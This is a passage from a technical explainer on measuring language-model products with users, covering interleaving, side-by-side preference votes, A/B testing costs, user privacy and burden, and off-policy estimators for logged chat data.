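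The model assumes that all users are alike, so it leaves out the gain from having each user compare both systems. It also assumes that the two rankings share no items, which is rarely true of two versions of the same search engine.

The gains in practice are much larger than in the six-item example. Bi and colleagues report a 60-fold gain in sensitivity from ten experiments at Amazon, close to Airbnb's 50-fold gain. In one of Airbnb's checks, engineers deliberately made the treatment worse by moving a random listing to the top. The A/B test took weeks to detect the harm to bookings, while interleaving detected it with one day's data from a fraction of the traffic.

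Reductions in sample size this large are plausible because most guests who want to travel will book something with either ranker. Suppose that 5% of visitors book a stay, and that a better ranker would raise this to 5.05%. By the formula in the previous section, an A/B test would need about 3 million visitors per group. Suppose also that in merged lists, 52% of the people who book choose a listing supplied by the better ranker. Detecting a split of 52 to 48 takes about 4,900 bookings. At a 5% booking rate, that requires about 98,000 visitors, roughly a sixtieth of the A/B test's total.

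### When the merged list picks the wrong winner

The same mechanism can mislead, because interleaving mostly measures how many bookings a ranker wins from the other ranker, while an A/B test measures how many it creates. A ranker that wins more bookings usually creates more too, but not always.

Zhang and colleagues describe a treatment that sorted listings by booking probability, then moved some of them to serve a second objective. It was meant to leave bookings unchanged, and in the A/B test it did, but it lost significantly in the interleaving test. The merged list placed the control's listings, which had the highest booking probability, beside listings the treatment had promoted for other reasons, and guests chose the control's. When guests saw only the treatment's list, they booked from that instead.

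Interleaving can disrupt the results of any ranker that optimizes its list as a whole. For instance, a ranker that spreads its results over several neighbourhoods loses that variety when the control's listings replace half of its own.

Airbnb compared interleaving with A/B testing in 29 cases where it had tested the same ranker both ways with little or no adjustment in between. The two methods agreed on the direction of the effect 82% of the time, and the correlation between their estimates was 0.6. Some of the disagreement must come from noise in the A/B tests, so these figures probably understate how well interleaving works. But the figures are too low for interleaving to replace A/B testing. Airbnb uses interleaving to choose which rankers are worth weeks of A/B testing.

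The size of an interleaving result is also hard to interpret. *Knowledge Distillation for Enhancing Walmart E-commerce Search Relevance Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search ranker trained to imitate a language model. Over 14 days of interleaving, shoppers added 0.06% more items to their carts from its results than from the old ranker's. In an A/B test, the new ranker raised the add-to-cart rate by 0.8% per session and 1.2% per visitor. The new ranker did better in both tests, but anyone who used the interleaving figure to predict the A/B gain would have greatly underestimated it.

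For rankers that design whole lists, Airbnb also developed an alternative, *counterfactual evaluation*. Each user sees the complete list from one ranker, while the software computes the other ranker's list in the background. When the user books a listing, the ranker that placed it clearly higher gets the credit. The method needed between a fifteenth and a hundredth of the traffic of an A/B test, depending on the measure used. Its combined measure correlated with A/B results at 0.65, about the same as interleaving. The method worked badly when one ranker made much better use of a guest's recent clicks than the other, because the stronger ranker could benefit from clicks on listings that the weaker one had shown.

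### Suggestions, recommendations and descriptions

Interleaving suits a language-model product best when the output is a list the user picks from. For example, an email program might offer three short replies, or a coding assistant might list possible problems in a file. Two models can each write such a list, and the product can merge the lists with competitive pairs and credit the model whose suggestion the user accepts.

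Interleaving suggested replies raises two difficulties that are less common in search. The first is that two language models may word the same reply differently, such as "Sounds good" and "Sounds great", whereas two search engines that return the same web page return exactly the same item. If the software treats the two replies as different, they form a competitive pair, and the user's choice between them is close to random. The software would need to recognise suggestions that mean the same thing and credit neither model. The second difficulty is that a good list of replies often covers different answers. If both models offer yes, no and maybe, a careless merge could offer yes twice and leave out no.

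Copilot Arena, the code-editor extension, shows one completion from each of two models, which is in effect the shortest possible interleaved list. Clark and Smith's 2021 study of story-writing models, cited in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), also used paired suggestions. No published live test appears to have merged longer lists of suggestions from two language models.

Recommendations are simpler to interleave because the items already exist and the model only helps choose them. *Continuous Online Evaluation of Recommendation Strategies in Social Science Academic Search* (Türkmen and Hienert, 2026) describes interleaved recommendations in a German search engine for social scientists. When someone opened the page for a dataset or a publication, two of five recommenders each produced a list of similar items, and the software used an ordinary interleaving method to merge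 them into one list of up to ten. Some recommenders used small language models to compare the meaning of titles and abstracts, one looked for shared words, and one predicted the next click from past browsing. Recommendations based on meaning did best overall, although the results varied with the type of item.

A company can also mix descriptions written by different models. A property website, for instance, could have one model describe half of the flats on a results page and another describe the rest, then count the clicks for each model. But a user who chooses between two flats is comparing the flats as well as the descriptions, so a cheap flat with a balcony may win despite a dull description. Two responses to the same request don't have this problem. The website would have to choose at random, for each user, which model's description of each flat to show. Over many users, each flat would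 then appear about equally often with each model's description, and neither model would benefit from having the better flats.

Even then, the winning descriptions might only draw clicks away from other flats on the same page. That would matter to an individual seller but not necessarily to the website, which would still need an A/B test to find out whether the descriptions help it rent out more flats.

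In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), people compared pairs of property descriptions from different models in an online survey. But no published live test appears to have mixed descriptions by two language models in one set of search results.

### Sources behind an answer

Many chatbots use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a search system called a retriever finds relevant passages and a language model uses them to write an answer, often with citations. Although the answer is continuous text, the passages are a ranked list, so a company can interleave passages from two retrievers before passing them to the model.

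*Interleaving for better RAG evaluation* (2025), an online Maven lesson by Max Irwin, proposes merging the retrievers' passages by team draft and crediting each retriever when the model cites one of its passages. Irwin suggests using citations because users who get a written summary tend to read it without clicking on any results, which leaves few clicks to count. Almost every answer has citations, so they would provide far more data.

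However, the language model now makes the choice, and the lesson's description calls the result a measure of "the LLM's preference". If one retriever finds a clearly written page with last year's tax deadline and the other finds a dense official notice with the new one, the model may cite the first. The comparison then credits the retriever that found that page, even though the user gets the wrong date. The citation may also not support the sentence it follows, as Miroyan and colleagues found for many of the links in Search Arena. A model may also favour passages because of their position in its input, so the company should randomize their order, as it would for human readers.

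Counting clicks on citations would add evidence from users, but such clicks are scarce. A thumbs-up can't be credited to one retriever, because the answer may draw on both. Citation credit is therefore most useful for showing which retriever supplies material the model uses. To learn which retriever gives users better answers, the company can compare two complete answers to the same request or assign a retriever at random. No published study appears to have checked whether the retriever that earns more citation credit is also the one users prefer.

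### Continuous text

There is no obvious way to interleave most chatbot responses, because each is a single piece of writing. *Future of Information Retrieval Research in the Age of Generative AI* (2024) concludes that generated responses will need new approaches to evaluation, unlike ranked lists returned for requests that call for them.

A company could split two models' answers into sentences and merge the sentences into one answer. Suppose a user asks how to roast a chicken, and one model recommends 80 minutes at 180 °C while the other recommends 55 minutes at 220 °C. Either recipe could work, but a merged answer might combine 80 minutes with 220 °C and overcook the chicken. The company couldn't sensibly attribute that error to either model, because neither recommended that combination.

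In terms of the outcome equation, interleaving treats the quality of a merged list $L$ as roughly the sum of the values of its items:

$$q(x, L) \approx \sum_{i \in L} v(x, i).$$

Interleaving assumes that a result keeps its value when its neighbours change, which is usually true of search results. The assumption held somewhat less well for Airbnb's whole-list ranker, and it fails badly for a continuous answer, because later sentences rely on earlier ones for their meaning. Users also rarely react to individual sentences, so even a coherent merged answer would provide little evidence of which system did better.

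Researchers do divide answers into parts for offline evaluation. *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* (2023) describes splitting responses into statements and assessing how useful each one is. Every statement stays in its original answer, which avoids the splicing problem, but the method relies on separate assessments instead of the behaviour of the person who asked. No published live experiment appears to have spliced two models' answers and credited each model for its sentences.

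Computing a second answer without showing it, as Airbnb does with rankings, doesn't solve the problem either. The listing a guest books usually appears in both rankings, so the software can look up its position in each. When a chatbot user is happy with an answer, there is no such item to look up in the unseen one.

### Switching models between turns

A conversation can be separated into turns, so a company could pick one of two models at random to write each reply and credit each model with the user's reactions to its messages. The closest published example comes from Chai Research, which runs a platform for entertainment chatbots. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called Blended that picked one of three small models at random for each reply. Each model's input was the whole conversation so far, including the other two models' replies.

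Chai built Blended as a product, not to compare its component models. To test it, the company randomly assigned new users to Blended, one of the three small models it combines, or OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5, and followed them for 30 days. Users spent more time with Blended than with any of the small models or GPT-3.5.

This is a problem for interleaving. Suppose the three models would keep users for 10, 11 and 12 minutes a day on their own, and the blend keeps them for 15. If the company divides the 15 minutes among the models in proportion to their turns, each gets credit for results it couldn't have achieved alone. Lu and colleagues suggest that the models influence one another through the shared conversation, and that the user benefits from the variety. A lively reply from one model gives the next model better material, and the user's enthusiastic answer may then count for the second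 model.

Random draws still allow a narrower comparison. At any given turn, the models face the same mix of earlier conversations, so the company can fairly compare users' immediate reactions to their replies. But several models wrote those conversations together. A model that is good at rescuing dull conversations will do well in the test, but it will have less opportunity to use that skill if its own conversations are never dull. To measure how a model performs over a whole conversation of its own, the company has to let it write all the replies, as Chai did in its A/B test.

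## What each design costs the company and the user

Side-by-side prompts and interleaving run two systems on one request, so the company has to generate more than for an ordinary answer. A side-by-side prompt also makes the user wait for the slower response, stop working, read both and choose. An A/B test avoids these problems, but some users get the worse version for as long as the test runs. All three designs require the company to record what people do, and sometimes what they write.

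### Waiting for the slower response

The best measurements of these costs come from Copilot Arena, the code-editor extension that shows completions in pairs. Over three months, Chi and colleagues collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, about seven each. The median vote came 7 seconds after the completions appeared.

The extension shows neither completion until both are ready, so the user always waits for the slower one. If the two models are equally fast and their delays are independent, the median wait for a pair equals the 71st-percentile wait for a single completion. Under the same assumptions, if 10% of single completions take more than three seconds, 19% of pairs do.

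Users were less likely to accept either completion when the wait was longer. Nobody delayed the completions at random, so part of the decline may have other causes, such as slower models writing completions that people liked less. Even so, Chi and colleagues changed how the extension picked its pairs. They estimated from past data how long each pair of models takes, and drew models $i$ and $j$ with probability

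$$p(i,j) = \frac{\exp(\theta_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k<l} \exp(\theta_{kl}/\tau)}.$$

The software learns the scores $\theta_{ij}$ by trying to reduce the expected wait, so fast pairs get high scores. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the scores matter. If one pair's score is 10 higher than another's, the first pair comes up about 22,000 times as often at a temperature of 1, but only 7.4 times as often at 5 and 2.7 times at 10. With temperatures between 5 and 10, the median wait fell from 1.61 seconds to 1.07.

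The rule speeds up responses by showing pairs that include a slow model less often, so the results for those pairs are less precise. It doesn't bias any single comparison, because the draw ignores the user and the code. Ten models form 45 pairs, so 11,604 votes average 258 per pair, enough to measure a win rate to within about 6 percentage points. Pairs that include a slow model get fewer votes than that, so their predicted win rates depend more on the Bradley–Terry model.

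### How many displays produce a vote

Copilot Arena's voting rate is hard to establish from the project's published counts. It served more than 4.5 million suggestions, which gives a rate of 0.26% if a "suggestion" is a pair of completions and 0.52% if it is a single completion. The paper doesn't define the term. The project had earlier reported more than 10,000 votes from more than 100,000 completions, a rate of roughly 10% or 20%, depending on the same definition. In an April 2025 post, Chi and colleagues gave 25,000 votes, still from "over 100K completions".

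These figures probably count different things. The extension requests completions automatically after a half-second pause, so many of the 4.5 million may have become useless when the programmer resumed typing. When the two completions were identical, or one was empty, the user saw only one. A company that wants a reliable vote rate should count only pairs that stayed on screen long enough to read.

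Feedback rates also depend on the product. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant inside Google, pressed a thumbs button on about 0.6% of some 36,000 turns. On compar:IA, users voted in 36% of conversations.

### A budget for a small preference

Suppose a company wants an 80% chance of detecting that users prefer version A 51% of the time, using the usual 5% threshold for a false alarm. It needs

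$$n = \frac{0.25 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.01^2} = 19{,}600$$

votes. If 0.5% of the displayed pairs produce a vote (a hypothetical rate), the company has to show about 3.9 million pairs, each with one extra generation. At a tenth of a cent per generation, the extra responses cost about $3,900. At 10 cents, which might be closer to the cost of a long answer, they cost $392,000.

At 7 seconds per vote, users spend about 38 hours voting. If the second response delays each pair by half a second, the waiting adds up to about 540 hours, nearly all of it for pairs that nobody votes on. Programmers can keep typing while they wait, so not all of this time is lost. Raising the share of pairs that get a vote from 0.5% to 5% would cut both the extra generations and the waiting by a factor of ten. Detecting a larger difference between the versions also takes fewer votes, only 4,900 for a 52% preference.

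A 51% vote share doesn't mean that a version succeeds 1 point more often. Suppose both versions' answers work for 45% of requests, only A's works for 6%, only B's for 5%, and neither for 44%. A then has a success rate of 51% and B 50%. If users choose the answer that works whenever only one does, and otherwise pick at random, A wins

$$6\% + \frac{89\%}{2} = 50.5\%$$

of the votes. Detecting that takes about 78,400 votes, roughly as many as the total number of requests in an A/B test for the same 1-point difference.

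A tie button would help a lot here. If users pressed it whenever both answers worked or both failed, A would win 6 of every 11 decisive votes, and the company would need only about 950 decisive votes, which would take about 8,600 comparisons to collect. But this assumes that users can tell which answer works. If they can't, a version with better formatting might win 60% of the votes without completing any more tasks.

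### Judging a whole website

Users need much longer to judge an agent's work than a code completion. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) analysed Arena Webdev Preferences, a dataset of 6,858 votes from Code Arena, where a user describes a website, two anonymous models each build it, and the user tries both. The median website had 1,540 lines of code, whereas Copilot Arena limits a completion to 20 lines by default. Users also have to run the result as well as read the code, because a game can compile and still freeze between scenes.

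The researchers kept only votes from users who had spent between 60 seconds and 10 minutes with the websites. Among these votes, the median time was 188 seconds and the mean was 230. Because of the cutoffs, these figures show how long users spent on a vote the researchers considered usable, not how long a typical visitor takes. At 230 seconds each, 19,600 votes would take users about 1,250 hours, compared with 38 hours for code completions. The company pays just as much to generate websites for a user who votes after 20 seconds, but the filter discards that vote.

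Models can do some of the testing. Gemini 3 Flash predicted users' choices 65.6% of the time from the code alone, and 69.1% of the time when it was also given a record of another model clicking through the websites. These predictions are useful for catching obvious failures, but too inaccurate to replace users' votes when two versions are close.

The time spent comparing may not help the user with the task, either. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) had two thirds of its participants compare two plans for solving a problem before following one, while the rest followed a plan without comparing. The groups did not clearly differ in accuracy or in how long they took to carry out the plan. The analysis left out cases where people in the group that didn't compare switched plans partway, so the comparison between groups isn't strictly random.

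### Users who get the worse version

Users bear most of the burden of an A/B test without knowing it. Detecting a 1-point difference in success takes 39,000 requests per group, so about 390 requests fail that the better version would have handled. A 5-point difference takes only about 1,600 requests per group and causes about 80 extra failures. Smaller differences cause more failures in total because halving the difference quadruples the length of the test. A company can limit the harm from a much worse version by stopping the test early, but it has to run the test for a long time to detect a slightly worse one.

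Side-by-side prompts protect users better than interleaving does, because users can use the better response if they recognise it. In an interleaved list, the worse system's items take up places that better items could have filled. But interleaving needs so much less traffic, about a fiftieth at Airbnb, that far fewer people see those items.

### Complaints about ChatGPT's prompts

Users on OpenAI's forum have complained about being asked to compare responses. In *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, which is about side-by-side comparisons despite its title, one user says that the two panes cut off the edges of the text on a tablet. This user skips the question or picks at random when short of time, and was shocked when a prompt appeared during a private conversation about illness and death in the family. In *Give users an option to opt out of response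 selection*, another user objects to doing unpaid testing and reports deleting the chat whenever the prompt appears.

These anecdotes come from people annoyed enough to post, so they don't show how common such reactions are, but they do show how a badly timed prompt can spoil the data. If a fifth of voters pick at random, a true preference of 51% shows up as 50.8%, and the company needs about 30,600 votes to detect it instead of 19,600. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a statistical model that estimates how attentive each user is, to separate careful votes from careless ones. Attentiveness will be difficult to estimate for users who vote only a few times, as most do if Copilot Arena is typical.

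Even attentive users can't express much through these features. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. About 76% had used the thumbs buttons, 63% had rated a regenerated response, and 29% had written a comment. Of the motives the survey listed for writing a comment, raising a social or ethical concern was the least common. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that the interface encourages quick, individual feedback about performance and gives users no way to discuss their feedback with each other or revise it. The survey covered early adopters and doesn't represent ChatGPT's users as a whole, but the point about revision applies to any vote. For example, a user who chooses a piece of code can't withdraw the vote if the code later breaks.

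### What a vote gives away

When someone votes in AI Studio, Google also records the conversation history and any uploaded files, so a vote that may take only seconds can give the company a long conversation. Google asks users not to give feedback on anything sensitive, confidential or personal. To follow that request, a user would have to check the whole conversation before voting.

The rules can also be unclear. OpenAI says it doesn't train on Temporary Chats, but it also says that giving feedback can override an opt-out from training. The user who complained about the prompt in a private conversation was in a Temporary Chat, and OpenAI's page doesn't explain which rule would apply to a vote there.

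A company that only wants to rank its models doesn't need to keep the prompts and responses. Copilot Arena always logs which models appeared, where each one was on the screen, how long they took and which one the user chose, but users can stop it from storing their code. Training a reward model requires the prompts and responses, so users give up more privacy than they do for ranking. Users who turn off storage still share their code, because the extension has to send the current file to the models' providers. When the two models come from different companies, two providers receive the file instead of one.

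Privacy rules may also limit whose preferences a company learns. The Code Arena data exclude users from the European Union, the United Kingdom and several other European countries, presumably because of data-protection law.

A side-by-side prompt at least makes the comparison visible to users. Users can't tell that they are in an A/B test or reading an interleaved list, so they can decline to take part only if the company tells them and offers an opt-out.

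### Using fewer prompts

A product can reduce the burden on users by counting something they would do anyway as a vote. In Copilot Arena, accepting a completion is the vote. Cohere's *Sending Feedback* gives the example of a writing assistant that suggests two replies to an email and logs the accepted one as preferred. The drawback is position bias, which was strong in Copilot Arena.

A large product can also ask each person very rarely. If 20% of users answer a prompt, collecting 19,600 votes requires 98,000 prompts. A product with 10 million weekly users could collect them in a week by asking about 1% of its users once. The burden on users also depends on how prompts are worded and timed. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), a study of AI agents that interrupt people with questions, counts a question's readability and justification as part of its burden, along with how often the agent asks.

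A company may also need fewer votes if it chooses which requests to pair. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that works like a series of bets. Each of two models starts with a stake of 1, which grows when the model wins a vote and shrinks when it loses. If the expected win rate is 60%, a win multiplies the stake by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. The test stops when either stake reaches 20. The worse model's stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the company can check the result after every vote. If the better model wins 60% of the votes, the test takes about 150 votes on average.

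The method is also more likely to choose requests for which a language model predicts a clear preference. This changes the mix of requests, so the method multiplies each update by $p/q$, where $p$ is the request's share of the traffic the company cares about and $q$ is the probability of choosing it.

In the earlier example, a trigger that fired three times as often for coding as for writing raised version A's overall win rate from 60% to 70%. Coding made up half of the traffic but three quarters of the comparisons, so a coding vote should have a weight of 2/3 and a writing vote a weight of 2. With A's win rates of 80% on coding and 40% on writing, the weighted result is

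$$0.75 \times 0.8 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.25 \times 0.4 \times 2 = 60\%.$$

On three existing datasets, the full method used 7 to 22% of the data and ranked models almost as well as methods that used every comparison. Most of the saving seems to come from stopping early and using a sorting algorithm to decide which models to compare. For a single pair of models, choosing requests by predicted preference needed fewer votes than random choice in only 57 to 59% of trials. Two other rules did worse than random choice. Picking the requests with the most uncertain outcome needed fewer votes in 12 to 38% of trials, and picking those with the least similar responses did so in 41 to 44%.

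Choosing useful requests would be harder in a live product, because the company can only decide, as each request arrives, whether to generate a second response. Since the gain from choosing is small, the company loses little by selecting requests at random, and it then doesn't need to weight the data to correct for how it chose them.

### When users want several responses

A comparison is least annoying when the user wanted another response anyway. In 2023, OpenAI asked ChatGPT users who had regenerated a response whether the new one was better, worse or the same. But people often regenerate a response because they dislike it, so the new one would probably be rated better more often than worse, even if both came from the same model.

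Copilot Arena also offered paired code edits, which appear only after the user highlights code and describes a change. The user expects a suggestion to review, so the comparison interrupts less than one that appears during typing. Arena reported 3,000 votes on these edits across six models.

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons to improve the answer the user receives. The system generates 20 answers to a question such as what to cook for dinner, asks the user to choose between a few pairs, and works out which answer suits that user best. The user benefits from voting, but the company has to generate 20 responses instead of two. All 20 come from the same model, so the votes can't show which of two model versions is better.

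The table compares the usual form of each design.

| | Side-by-side prompt | Random assignment (A/B test) | Interleaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generations per request | Two responses | One response | Two lists, one from each system, merged into one |
| User effort | Waits for both responses, reads them and votes | Ordinary use | Ordinary use |
| Kind of contrast | Whole responses within one context | Groups of users, conversations or requests | Parts of one output within one context |
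| Outcomes it can measure | Which response the user prefers | Success rates, return visits and other delayed outcomes, if the unit of assignment allows | Clicks, purchases or acceptances that belong to one item |

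## Logs in which nobody randomized the response

Logs of ordinary use contain far more requests than any experiment. How much a company can learn from them about candidate responses depends on what determined which user got which response.

### What chose the response

In these logs, the user often chose the model, and the choice depended partly on the task. Anthropic found that in its chat product, the share of conversations using its Opus models rose by 1.5 percentage points for every extra $10 an hour that a task pays in the labour market. In other products, a router picks the model, or the model depends on the user's subscription because only paying users can use the best one.

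The response a user gets can also depend on when a new version is released. If it replaces the old one overnight, the company can compare the weeks before with the weeks after, but usage may change in the meantime. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations in Anthropic's samples, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Some systems use *deterministic decoding*, which always gives the model's most probable response, so each context produces only one response.

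Two conditions determine whether a log can support a fair comparison. Let $x$ be everything the company recorded before the response, meaning the context and any user traits, and let $a$ be the response or version. Write $Y(a)$ for the outcome the user would have with $a$, and $\pi_0(a \mid x)$ for the propensity, the probability that the logging policy shows $a$ given $x$. Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, state the conditions as

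$$Y(a) \perp A \mid X \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi_0(a \mid x) > 0 \ \text{ wherever the new policy would use } a.$$

The left-hand condition is *unconfoundedness*. Among users with identical records, the response they got must be unrelated to how well they would have done with each response. The right-hand condition is *overlap*, which requires that such users had some chance of getting each response the company wants to evaluate.

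| What chose the response | Unconfoundedness | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Fails if unrecorded skill or taste affects the choice | Usually holds, though some choices are rare |
| A router with fixed rules | Holds if the log includes everything the router used | Fails wherever the rules always pick the same model |
| The subscription | Fails if the log omits it and paying users differ from others | Fails for models that a subscription excludes |
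| A release date | Fails if the analysis ignores the date and usage changed | Fails if the analysis includes the date, since no day has both versions |
| Deterministic decoding by one model | Holds, because the context settles the response | Fails for every other response |

The conditions can conflict, as they do with the release date. Adding information to $x$ makes unconfoundedness more believable but makes it harder to find two users with the same record and different responses. A gradual rollout, in which some users get the new version a week before others, would at least put both versions in the log on the same days.

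### Three estimators

If both conditions hold, a company can correct the log by *inverse-propensity weighting*, which treats responses the way the earlier correction for who votes treated voters:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,A_i = a} \frac{Y_i}{\pi_0(a \mid x_i)}.$$

Take the log from the first section, in which 90% of the experts got terse answers and 90% of the novices got step-by-step ones. A novice with a terse answer had a propensity of 0.1, so that novice counts ten times and stands in for the nine others who got something else. For the 2,000 users, the formula gives

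$$\text{terse: } \frac{720/0.9 + 40/0.1}{2{,}000} = 60\%, \qquad \text{step-by-step: } \frac{85/0.1 + 405/0.9}{2{,}000} = 65\%.$$

These are the true success rates, and the misleading 27-point lead for terse answers has gone.

The correction costs precision. In the step-by-step group, 100 experts have a weight of 10 and 900 novices have a weight of about 1.1, so the experts' results, although few, make up half of the estimate. The *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted users who would be about as informative, is

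$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{2{,}000^2}{100 \times 10^2 + 900 \times (1/0.9)^2} = 360,$$

or 36% of the 1,000 users in that group. The estimated 5-point benefit of step-by-step answers has a standard error of about 3 points, compared with about 2 in a randomized test of the same size. This log is therefore too small to show that the benefit is real.

The *direct* estimator uses predictions instead of weights. The company trains a model $\hat m(x,a)$ to predict the outcome from the record and the response, applies it to every user as if they had all received $a$, and takes the average:

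$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat m(x_i, a).$$

If the predictions are correct, at 80% for experts and 40% for novices, the estimate for terse answers is again 60%. Direct estimates tend to be less noisy than weighted ones, but any error in the predictions carries over into them.

The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the predictions and uses weighting to correct them:

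$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat m(x_i,a) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,A_i=a} \frac{Y_i - \hat m(x_i,a)}{\pi_0(a\mid x_i)}.$$

The estimator is correct on average if either the prediction model or the propensities are right. Suppose the prediction model is poor and gives everyone a 76% chance of success with a terse answer. Among the users who got one, experts had 36 more successes than predicted and novices had 36 fewer. Weighting with the correct propensities changes these to 40 more and 360 fewer, which lowers the estimate by 320/2,000, or 16 points, to the correct 60%. If instead the predictions are right and the propensities are wrong, the prediction errors within each group average zero, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate.

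### Missing traits and missing comparisons

If the company didn't record who is an expert, all three estimators fail. Half of all users got terse answers, so everyone appears to have a propensity of 0.5 and gets the same weight. Weighting then returns the original 76% and 49%. The direct estimator has no data on expertise, so it predicts the same two numbers. The doubly robust estimator combines both mistakes and also gives 76% for terse answers, because it protects against a badly built model but not against a missing variable.

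It is unknown whether conversations contain enough information to fill that gap. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) calls it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to correct router data. *Causal LLM Routing* (2025) describes how to train a router on logs in which one model answered each query, while adjusting for how the old system assigned the queries. Frauen and colleagues report that such adjustments can improve routing substantially. But the adjustments can use only what is in the log, where an expert who writes a short, casual request may look just like a novice.

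Now suppose the company recorded expertise perfectly, but no novice ever got a terse answer. Novices' propensity to get one is zero, so the weighted sum contains only experts. The true success rate of terse answers across all 2,000 users is 60%. Dividing the weighted sum by 2,000 gives an estimate of 40%, as if every novice would have failed. Dividing by the sum of the weights, a common variant, gives 80%, as if every novice were an expert.

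A prediction model will still extrapolate a success rate for novices who get terse answers. It might be built on the assumption that step-by-step answers help novices by the same 5 points as experts, and so subtract 5 from the novices' 45% to get 40%. That estimate is correct in this example, but only because the assumption happens to be true. The company would have the same log if novices would have succeeded only 20% of the time with terse answers.

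One option is to report a range, a method called *partial identification* that Frauen and colleagues recommend considering. If novices' success rate with terse answers could be anything from 0 to 100%, the overall rate lies between 40% and 90%, which is too wide a range to help choose between the two styles. Very weak overlap is little better than none. If 10 of the 1,000 novices had received terse answers, each would have a weight of 100, and the 910 users with terse answers would give an estimate only about as precise as one from 40 equally weighted users.

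A larger log reduces the noise from weak overlap, but it doesn't help if there is no overlap. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found the same weakness in experiments with reward models, where knowing the labeller's objective didn't help without mismatched cases to learn from.

### Learning from logs with no variation

Well before chatbots, commercial translation systems showed users only the most probable translation, so their logs contained no alternatives, which is the extreme case of missing overlap. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler nevertheless improved a translation system with such a log in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (2017).

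With no randomness, every logged translation has a propensity of 1, and weighting reduces to maximising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\, \pi_w(y_t \mid x_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for logged translation $y_t$, between 0 and 1, and $\pi_w$ is the system in training. This objective has a useless solution. No reward is negative, so the system can maximise the sum by giving every logged translation a probability of 1, including the bad ones.

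Lawrence and colleagues first divided the sum by the total probability of the logged translations, so that raising the probability of a poor translation lowers the average. But the system can still score perfectly by concentrating only on the few best-rewarded sentences. Lawrence and colleagues therefore added predicted rewards for translations that the old system had never shown, much as the doubly robust estimator does.

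They tested this by adapting a German–English system to TED talks. Before adaptation, the system scored 22.8 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of similarity to a human translation. Dividing alone raised the score by 0.7 points, and including predicted rewards increased the gain to as much as 2.0. Tuning on human translations gained 2.8. When the researchers logged random translations instead, the best gain was 2.1, only 0.1 more than without randomness.

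The researchers attribute this result to *implicit exploration*. The old system gave each sentence only one translation, but it translated the same phrase differently in different sentences, so the log contained variation at the level of phrases. This explanation is plausible for a phrase-based translation system, but relying on implicit exploration would be unreliable for a chatbot, because the surrounding words determine which variant appears and may also reveal who is asking. The experiment had no users to create such confounding, because the researchers simulated the feedback from existing human translations.

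Finding a better system was also easier than measuring how good it was. Using 10,000 randomly logged TED sentences, the researchers estimated the score of the system tuned on human translations. Their three estimators overestimated it by 4 to 8 BLEU points on average, more than the gap between the old system and the tuned one.

In *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, Lawrence and Riezler (2017) analysed similar degenerate solutions for both random and deterministic logs. They considered learning directly from live users unrealistic for commercial systems, because of the delay and because companies want to test updates offline first. Practice has since moved much closer to live learning, and Cursor's training loop takes five hours.

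### A model's own randomness

Most chatbots *sample* their responses, drawing each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. One model's responses to identical contexts therefore differ only by chance. If the company stores everything the model received and the probability of every token, the log satisfies unconfoundedness by design, and the propensities are known.

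In principle, the company could use this log to evaluate a new model $\pi$ without showing its responses to anyone. It would weight each logged response of $T$ tokens by

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The ratios multiply across tokens, so small differences per token can produce extreme weights. If the new model makes each token 5% more likely, a 200-token response gets a weight of $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. If it makes each token 5% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004.

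Ratios that vary randomly above and below 1 partly cancel. If each token's ratio is equally likely to be 1.05 or 0.95, a log of 200-token responses keeps 61% of its effective sample size. At 2,000 tokens it keeps less than 1%, and if the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, even the 200-token log keeps only 0.04%. So reweighting whole texts works only for short responses and models that are almost the same.

That limit is less restrictive during training, where each version differs little from the one before. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes weights of this kind to keep a reward model up to date as the language model changes. The method gives more weight to old comparisons between responses that the current model is likely to write, and refits the reward model without collecting new votes. Each weight covers both responses in a pair,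 so the ratios multiply over twice as many tokens.

Weights should average 1 if the recorded probabilities are right and the sample is large enough. *Advantage Matching* (2026) plots the weights for whole responses during training and finds that their averages deviate from 1, which it attributes to a mismatch between the model in training and the one that generated the samples. A company that wants to use propensities therefore has to record those of the system that served the response.

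Sampling also produces less variety than a company needs. Schweisthal and colleagues point out that the randomness is often local. For example, a model that nearly always gives step-by-step answers will vary its wording, but it may never produce a terse answer for comparison.

### Comparing kinds of response

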